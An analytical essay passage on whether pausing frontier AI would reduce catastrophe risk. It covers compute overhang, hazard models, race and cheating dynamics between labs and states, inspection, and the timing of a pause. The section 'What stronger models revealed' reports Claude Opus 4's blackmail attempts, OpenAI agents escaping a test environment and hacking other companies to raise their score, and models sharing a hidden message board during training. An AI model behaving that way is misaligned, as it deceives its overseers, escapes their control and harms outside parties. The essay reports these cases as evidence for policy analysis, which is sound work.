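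Whether algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate during a pause depends on how much the research needs large experiments. *Pause For Thought* supposes that a pause might slow this progress only very slightly, by leaving researchers fewer big models to test ideas on. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute for experiments as the main input to algorithmic progress. In its forecast, which uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, slower compute growth means that AI can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute and doesn't test this. It also concerns a general shortage of compute, whereas most pause proposals would forbid only the largest training runs.

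If a pause limited only large training runs, a company could use the chips it had reserved for one giant run to do thousands of small experiments. Researchers would keep finding methods that work on small models, perhaps faster than before. Companies would also build up a backlog of methods that might help only very large models, and would try them when the pause ended. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to prevent this, but it would require policing what scientists may study.

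Companies would also use some of the stored progress before the pause ended. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This is the price of running models, not training them, and the drop reflects better chips, better algorithms and market forces. When models are cheaper to run, a company can run more copies of an existing model or let each copy work longer on a problem, and both can produce better results without new training. So AI would keep getting somewhat more capable, and somewhat more dangerous, during the pause.

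### A year's pause, step by step

Judging whether catching up quickly is dangerous requires comparing the danger of the whole path with and without a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does this for the takeoff period in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it surpasses top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

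In the model, the danger of losing control of AI has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues with each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

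Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.386 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan takes two of his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the other inputs are his own assumptions. Half the danger is state hazard and half is step hazard. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which AI crosses in the last three months. A company's compute doubles every six months under any rule, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The danger ends when the takeoff ends, for instance because AI that is still under control can then help align its successors.

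Suppose that safety research achieves nothing, so only the timing matters, and that the company pauses for 12 months at the start. Its compute quadruples during the pause. It then advances twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause, and is still about 35 percent faster near the end. It reaches the final milestone 11.2 months after resuming, instead of the 18 months it would have taken without a pause, so the Milestone arrives only 5.2 months late. In this scenario, AI does advance faster after a pause, and the faster progress makes up more than half of the 12-month delay.

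The step hazard is the same with or without the pause, because the company covers the same range of capability. Only the state hazard differs:

change in total hazard = exposure while waiting − exposure saved after resuming

The company waits 12 months with its first model, at a hazard of 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. It then spends less time at every later level, which subtracts 0.201. The cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 percent to just over 70 percent.

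The fast catch-up after the pause, which critics see as the danger, lowers the risk here. Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the takeoff has about 250 times the monthly state hazard of the first. The pause adds a year with a low-hazard model but removes several weeks with the most hazardous ones.

A year's pause lowers the risk only if the company starts it early. The risk it removes changes little with the starting date, but the risk added by waiting grows as the model in use gets more dangerous. The two are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8. After that, a year's pause raises the risk, by 7.7 points if it begins at month 15.

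Other assumptions also change the answer. In the table below, the first three results are Gan's. The other three come from putting different inputs into his formulas, again assuming that safety research achieves nothing and that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

| Scenario for a 12-month pause | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff | −4.7 points |
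| Pause begins at month 15 | +7.7 points |
| Pause at the start of a 36-month takeoff | −2.3 points |
| Compute grows 2.5 times a year instead of 4 | −3.6 points |
| Compute stands still during the pause | +0.7 points |
| Step hazard grows with the square of speed | +2.7 points |

The row with slower compute growth matters because four times a year may be too fast. Gan points out that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but that measures training runs, not the chips a company owns. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, the rate for chip sales, the benefit is smaller but in the same direction.

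All these numbers rest on judgments, and Gan says they describe a scenario and aren't estimates. He notes that other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far lower than 75 percent. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the same early pause would lower it by about 2.7 percentage points.

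### Why a steady slowdown does worse

A pause puts all the waiting at one level of capability, while a slowdown spreads it over every level, including the most dangerous ones. Gan proves that if safety research achieves nothing, any constant cut in the share of compute that goes to capability research raises the total hazard, as long as models in use pose any danger. This is because the company takes the same steps but spends longer at each level.

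In one example, a rule cuts that share from 50 percent to 7.7 percent. The takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes companies do their research with models 21 months old raises the chance by 16.8 points, because it slows them most near the end of the takeoff, when each extra month adds the most risk. This rule works like the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's November plan, but its delay is far longer, so we can infer little from its effect about how much harm, if any, his version would do.

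These results reverse once safety research is productive enough, and few supporters of a slowdown expect it to achieve nothing. Still, the calculation shows how much a slowdown's value depends on how well people use the time, though in this model an early pause can help even if they waste it.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Gan's main result assumes that step hazard depends only on the total distance advanced, not on how quickly the steps come or how large each one is. Belrose worries that large, sudden advances are more dangerous, a possibility the model rules out by assumption. Gan acknowledges this and warns that fast catching up could add risk if hazard grew more than proportionally with speed.

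Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out the condition for technology in general. They let the danger of developing new technology depend on speed raised to some power. Suppose that development goes twice as fast, so that people spend half as long at each level:

- With a power of 1, the monthly danger doubles. It lasts half as long, so the total stays the same.
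- With a power of 2, the monthly danger quadruples, and the total doubles.
- With a power of ½, the monthly danger rises by about 41 percent, and the total falls by about 29 percent.

A power of 1 makes sense if each new technology carries a fixed risk, however quickly one follows another. A higher power makes sense if people need time between advances to find and correct faults. If new models arrive faster than anyone can test them, testers will miss problems they would have caught at a slower pace, and several poorly understood systems may come into use together. A higher power seems more plausible for AI, at least once progress outpaces the people checking it, but nobody has measured the power.

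By Gan's formulas, the early pause in his scenario becomes harmful only if the power is above about 1.6. Below that, the faster climb reduces state hazard by more than it adds step hazard. With a power of 2, the added step hazard is larger, and the chance of catastrophe rises to nearly 78 percent. A higher power also strengthens the case for steady slowdowns, since going slowly would then make each step safer.

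Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue more generally that if the danger comes from the level of technology people have reached, and the world is on course to become safe eventually, moving faster shortens the dangerous period. Their revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high, because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety and new technology can solve some of the problems that old technology caused.

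That argument doesn't easily apply to an AI pause. It concerns all technologies speeding up or slowing down together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back a particular dangerous one may be safer. In one of their examples, protection improves over time regardless of how the dangerous technology develops, and speeding up that technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. An AI pause resembles this example if researchers and lawmakers can keep improving protection while model development is paused, but it resembles the general case if protection improves only along with the models.

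### Making the overhang smaller

Supporters of a pause can answer the overhang argument by including hardware in it, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, declare their compute and let inspectors count the chips. But counting chips does not stop compute from growing. At the recent rate, price-performance would rise about sevenfold over the five years, and the AI Futures Project warns that compute left idle under an agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Growing compute also makes cheating quicker. In Gan's example, the time a rival needs to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years.

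In Gan's scenario, the early pause helps because compute keeps growing, so the company can later get past the dangerous levels quickly. Freezing hardware for the year would remove that benefit, which supporters of a freeze may not expect, and a pause in which nobody learned anything would then raise the chance of catastrophe slightly, to 75.7 percent. A hardware freeze therefore makes most sense to people who think that danger rises steeply with speed, or who fear secret training. It is also harder to achieve politically, since it would affect gamers, scientists and every business that uses the same chips.

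Governments could instead lift the limits gradually. In Gan's equations, a company that resumes after a year's pause with one-eighth of its compute in capability research, instead of half, follows its original path exactly a year late, with no burst of speed. It can use the rest of its compute for customers or safety research. Governments could use the AI Futures Project's proposed cap on compute for AI research to set such a limit.

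Belrose objects that even if a pause were phased out gradually, the hardware available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true of any phase-out that eventually lets companies catch up, because catching up requires faster improvement than there would have been otherwise. A limit that keeps companies a year behind avoids the problem, but regulators would have to keep it in place while companies owned four times as many chips as they needed for the permitted pace. Belrose expects regulators to fail, because countries that never paused would be catching up and the pressure to end all limits would grow.

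Some advocates of a pause reply that overhang hardly matters, because AI that does AI research without people will speed up progress far more. Gan's scenario partly supports them. Without a pause, research becomes 28 times faster over the takeoff, with better models contributing a factor of 10 and more compute a factor of almost 3. A year's overhang multiplies the speed by 2 at first and by about 1.35 near the end. METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggests that the speed can double without a pause.

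But the two effects multiply each other. Automated researchers run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them. An overhang that was fairly harmless in 2023, when people did nearly all the research, would matter more if it were released just as AI became able to do the research alone.

Automated research does more to weaken Belrose's assumption, in the 2023 essay, that AI would advance gradually if nobody interfered. On that assumption, a pause could only put a safe pace at risk. The acceleration that Amodei and METR describe casts doubt on it. If AI would advance suddenly anyway, critics have to show that a pause would make the advance more sudden or more dangerous. Gan's scenario shows that an early pause might make the advance faster and still lower the total risk.

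## Would less careful developers take the lead?

In Gan's scenario, the only company at the frontier pauses for a year and still has no rivals there when it restarts. Real companies do have rivals, and critics expect the least careful ones to take the most advantage of a pause.

They argue that restraint selects for less careful developers. Those who worry most about safety agree to stop first and keep their word, while those who worry least refuse, cheat or move somewhere else. The longer the restraint lasts, the more of the frontier belongs to people who care least about the danger. Amodei supplies a premise for this argument in his November essay, where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

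A pause backfires in this way only if it binds some developers and not others, the developers it doesn't bind are less careful, and they catch up before it ends. A coordinated pause that binds every developer doesn't meet the first condition. So this is an argument against unilateral pauses and against coordinated ones that fail to bind some developers.

### How the work would move

Belrose's 2023 essay predicts what would happen if the United States and some of its allies paused while other countries carried on:

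- Illegal labs would appear inside the pausing countries and rent computers abroad to escape detection.
- The researchers who care least about safety would join labs in countries without a pause. Many wouldn't even have to move, since they can work remotely.
- Governments outside the pause would put money into AI to leap ahead while they had the chance.
- Legal labs would look for gaps in the definition of a frontier model, for instance by training a model that is smaller than the limit but more efficient.

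Economists call it leakage when an activity shrinks where a rule applies and grows where it doesn't. No country has paused frontier AI, so nobody has observed leakage from a pause, but some of these routes look easier than others. To train a frontier model, an illegal lab would need to rent a very large data centre from a willing foreign owner. Governments that want to catch up already have reasons to spend, so only the spending that a pause adds counts against it. The movement of researchers may be the most serious route. If Scher and colleagues are right about how few people can advance the field, a few hundred departures would matter.

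### Companies that stop alone

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its reasoning closely followed the selection argument. Anthropic said that if one developer stops while others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

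A company that profits from continuing development has an interest in this conclusion, so the decision is better evidence of what developers will do than of what would be safest. It fits what Amodei has asked for since. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his September plan as an attempt to make pacing verifiable and coordinated, so that it doesn't depend on each company's restraint. Companies still pause briefly on their own, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent delays show, but they seem to think they can pause only for weeks, not for an open-ended period.

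*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally advanced labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A lab that goes faster gets its payoff earlier and has better odds of winning the market. If its speed causes a catastrophe, it loses only its own stake, although its rivals lose theirs too. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A one-month extension of a rule binding all three labs would be worthwhile if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

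In the main scenario, all three labs spend half their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two cut their share to 35 percent, and the chance falls to 57 percent. If a common rule made all three almost stop, the chance would fall to 6 percent. One lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. The difference is smaller if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule (which would then allow somewhat more research) lowers the chance by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

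In this model, a lab that stops alone does some good, whereas under the selection argument it would do harm. But Gan assumes that every lab puts the same effort into safety, so the calculation omits any harm from the most careful lab falling behind. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the commercial prize, and they may speed up if the prize is smaller.

Voluntary safety promises don't change these incentives much. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety work from 5 to 25 percent,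 the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but the labs would also race faster and lose part of the benefit.

### When two firms hold each other back

Rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

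A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. The result then depends on two cutoffs:

| Danger of racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
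| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, because always racing no longer pays |

Above the lower cutoff, the danger outweighs what both firms gain by advancing together. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races, because that firm weighs the danger against everything it gains from its own advance. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a danger of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up. The first firm earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to make it race.

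Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its newest models for some months can use that time to build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten it. Amodei's first step would therefore let rivals see that nobody was secretly speeding up, as well as check safety.

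The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at lower levels of danger. The model also assumes that they know how dangerous racing is, but real developers disagree about the danger.

### The argument about China

Most public debate about selection concerns countries, especially China. A law that pauses every American company prevents careless ones from overtaking careful ones, but the pause is still unilateral if China doesn't join.

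According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei shares more of this view than the dispute suggests. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Under his plan, no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, to protect their lead, he supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better defences against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

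Beijing's reply was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

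Critics can't treat that reply as a refusal to pause, because Amodei hadn't offered China a pause on equal terms. He had proposed that democratic countries slow down together, keep China behind, and then try to bring authoritarian governments in. Chinese officials rejected that plan, but we don't know how they would answer a different offer. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their main pacing strategy, the leader waits for the follower to catch up before both go on together. An American government that insists on keeping its lead can't follow that strategy.

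Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be decisive. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. A lead may still be worth something, but these objections shift the burden of proof to people who would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to keep one.

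### How long a leader could wait

*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's paper on two countries, estimates how long the leader could stop before being overtaken. The leader is six months ahead, and a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it reaches a leader that has stopped after

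catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead. A leader six months ahead can therefore pause for about 12 months.

That is twice as long as Scher and colleagues expected an American pause to last, but it depends on the follower being weak. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. This is one reason American supporters of pacing insist on chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most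 significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, for instance by protecting algorithms better, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

The table gives the chance of catastrophe anywhere in the world. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to intervene against the other country's AI. In the last column, both countries complete their takeoffs.

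| Policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause 24 months and work on safety | 6.7% | 79% |
| Leader alone obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

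In the middle column, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a risk of 29 percent, surprisingly close to the 27 percent if both countries paused for 12 months. Coordination helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The leader alone would have to end its pause after 12 months, but two countries that kept their word could pause for 24 months and bring the risk below 7 percent.

These gains come largely from safety research. During the pause, the leader moves half its compute from capability research to safety. By Gan's formulas, this makes each later stage of its takeoff roughly 80 to 90 percent less dangerous. He calibrated the value of safety research to a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not to data. The benefit is smaller if takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff, the risk is 87 percent under racing, 49 percent under the best unilateral pause, and 26 percent under a 24-month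 mutual pause.

The last column, where the follower does only half as much safety research as the leader does at full speed, is much closer to what critics fear. If nothing ends the follower's takeoff early, it restores most of the risk the leader avoided by pausing for a year, and the pause lowers the total risk by only 5 points. Sharing safety work helps more than a longer pause would. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a unilateral pause would fall from 94 to 47 percent. So the selection argument is strongest when the follower is careless and nobody can stop it, and a leader that pauses has good reason to publish its safety findings.

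The policies in the bottom two rows clearly backfire. Without a follower, a ceiling on monthly risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and doing research with older models would lower it to 68. With a follower racing, both policies raise the risk to the world. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels with less safety knowledge. A government that tested such a rule only on its own companies would wrongly conclude that it had made the world safer.

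### When a rival would stop too

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest if states fear losing control of superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win.

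What each state does depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. Suppose that the two are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and both have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas:

- If a loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
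- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, a coordinated pause is stable once both states trust it, but a unilateral one isn't. The thresholds also depend on how much the winner gains over the loser. If that advantage is 30 percent smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so governments that expect less from winning would stop at a lower level of fear. Bauschard's doubts about the value of a lead therefore matter for whether a pause is possible.

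When one state is well ahead, the model can produce the outcome critics predict, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the frontrunner would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both raced, and a loss of control is twice as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner then does best to pause whether or not the laggard races, and the laggard does best to race. The less careful developer does gain ground in this case, because the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 percent.

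Yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5 percent, because the frontrunner still wins two times out of three and now does so safely. The pause would raise the total risk only if a racing laggard's own risk were more than 58 percent, nearly four times the frontrunner's. This calculation assumes that a pausing state eliminates its own risk and that the contest ends with the first winner, and it counts only loss of control. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would itself be a disaster will care more about the rise in the laggard's chance of winning, from 10 to 33 percent.

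Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control is growing and that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the international declaration at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern more than willingness to give up an advantage. Trump's answer in September 2026 suggests that his government still thinks there is a race worth winning.

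### Why an agreement weakens with time

If both countries do agree to stop, their relative positions stay the same, but their chips keep accumulating. The later the follower starts cheating, therefore, the less time it needs to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the leader has 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme if the follower begins on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it begins after two years.

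Gan uses a simple game to work out how long an agreement could last. He gives each country a value of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the agreement collapses into a race. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of being caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent

As the time for catching the cheat shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent. Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the agreement. At the costs Gan assumes, they will pay for a discovery rate of at most 5.6 percent a month.

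| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Monthly discovery rate needed | Do both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, far short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to almost 32 months. Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader extends it to 25.5 months, because a safer agreement is worth more to both sides.

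Gan chose the values in this game without evidence, and other values change the result a lot. If the game uses the catastrophe risks from his main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so it can't credibly threaten to respond to cheating by racing again. Safety research makes the threat credible by month 6.1, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the countries gain so little from stopping that the agreement fails almost at once. On the other hand, Gan leaves out repeated renewals, which might make cooperation easier. Being overtaken may also matter less than he assumes, because in his scenario a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still complete its takeoff first.

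### What inspectors would have to find

Counting chips, the core of most proposals, covers only part of this. Developers use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and build stronger models, so a country could cheat inside a data centre that it had declared. Inspectors would need to detect:

- chips and data centres that a country hasn't declared;
- declared chips that developers have switched to capability research;
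- stronger models that developers use internally and don't release;
- progress by copying, whether through theft, distillation or the use of a rival's published methods;
- a safety programme that exists only on paper, if the agreement requires one.

Copying matters because most of the follower's early progress in Gan's scenario comes from diffusion. A follower could close much of the gap with little research of its own, and inspectors who looked only for large training runs might miss this progress.

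Inspectors would also have to detect cheating faster as the pause went on. Detecting it after ten months would be soon enough if the follower started cheating on the first day of the agreement, but too late if it started after a year, because by then it would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

A 32 percent chance of discovery may deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of escaping discovery. Governments that regard a secret breakout as a mortal threat would probably want much closer inspection. That requires more openness, and states often reject arms control because the openness needed to prove compliance would expose them to attack. Gan acknowledges this problem but counts only the financial cost of inspection. He also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race that neither country wanted.

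### The pause people ask for and the pause they get

Many advocates reply that the selection argument applies to a policy they don't want. The 2023 letter was addressed to all AI labs, and Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, want worldwide limits. If every developer stops, no careless one is left to take the lead.

Belrose replies that campaigners should be judged by the pause governments would actually adopt. Each country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign an agreement, or by signing it and secretly continuing development. People in China are also among the most optimistic about AI. A campaign in Western countries might therefore persuade only Western governments. Whether Western politics would produce a pause limited to those countries is a separate question.

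Some proposals, including the AI Futures Project's plan and Sanders and Casar's bill, begin with a unilateral pause. Based on the models above, such a pause need not backfire if it is short, developers use it for safety research, and the government can end it before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project would end its pause if China seemed determined to race, but Sanders and Casar's would last until the new regulator had its rules in place, no matter how close a rival was to catching up.

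## Would pausing early cost safety research, or a better pause later?

In Gan's calculations, a pause usually does much more good when developers spend it on safety research. Some critics argue that safety researchers need new frontier models to test their ideas on, so an early pause would hold back their work. Others argue that a pause would help most once dangerous systems exist, and that stopping too soon wastes public patience and the lead over rivals. Both arguments depend on how well lessons from today's models apply to stronger ones.

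### Learning from working models

Belrose's 2023 essay describes alignment research as a feedback loop. Researchers watch how a model behaves, correct it when it misbehaves, and watch again. A pause would limit them to the models that existed when it began. In 2023 the best of these was GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well, so researchers would learn little more from experiments on it.

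Belrose adds that safety research and capability research are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made language models safer and much more useful. So a government that wanted to stop capability research might also require approval for safety experiments, which would slow them down.

For evidence, Belrose points to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work did very little to help align powerful AI and that some of it spread misleading ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, led the theoretical research and, by Belrose's account, later admitted that it had failed. Belrose expects a pause to bring back those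 conditions.

But researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas researchers during a pause would keep the ones they had. The history is good evidence that safety research goes better with a real model to study. It is much weaker evidence about how much researchers in a pause would lose by studying last year's model instead of this year's.

### What stronger models revealed

Since 2023, stronger models have supported Belrose's view of how researchers learn, but not Belrose's optimism about what they would find.

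Anthropic found Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts by testing the model, then changed its training. This is the feedback loop Belrose described. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment by carrying out a long series of actions on their own. GPT-4 could hardly have done this, so researchers limited to it could only have speculated about such a failure.

The same breakout counts against another of Belrose's premises, that alignment was going well and that training would tend to remove dangerous plans. Belrose called AI models white boxes because developers can read and change every number inside them. Training adjusts those numbers towards whatever scores well, so Belrose expected it to weaken any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan wouldn't help the score. But OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies because doing so helped their score, and training can strengthen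 bad behaviour that raises the score.

Developers who can read a model's numbers may still not notice what it is doing. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, which OpenAI discovered only after the breach at Hugging Face.

Advocates of a pause can use this case to answer the claim that researchers would run out of things to study. Most proposals leave existing models available, and developers plainly don't understand those models well. If a company needs months to discover that its models share a message board, a newer model may add to the backlog of unstudied problems faster than it adds to knowledge. A pause would then hold back safety research only a little at first, and more as researchers worked through the problems they could study in existing models. On this account, a six-month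 pause in 2023 would probably have set safety research back little, while a ten-year pause at GPT-4 might have set it back a great deal.

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Bostrom bases an argument about timing on the value of studying real systems. He divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy as AGI (artificial general intelligence), a term he deliberately leaves loose. Phase 2 is any time they then choose to wait before deploying it.

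During Phase 1, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on the real one. Once the real system exists, they can test it in confinement, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, which he calls a "safety windfall". The burst fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

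In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year. Phase 2 begins when the system arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years of Phase 2, which would take more than 12 years at the Phase 1 rate.

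Waiting also has drawbacks, because people go on dying and the model gives less weight to later benefits. The table shows how long a pause after AGI becomes available would best balance these drawbacks against the added safety, according to Bostrom. The first column gives the risk that AI kills everyone if nobody does any more safety work.

| Initial risk | AGI available now | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years |
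|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows at those points, so the lengths largely follow from his assumptions. He gives reasons for expecting a burst of safety progress that fades, but no data on how large it would be or how long it would last.

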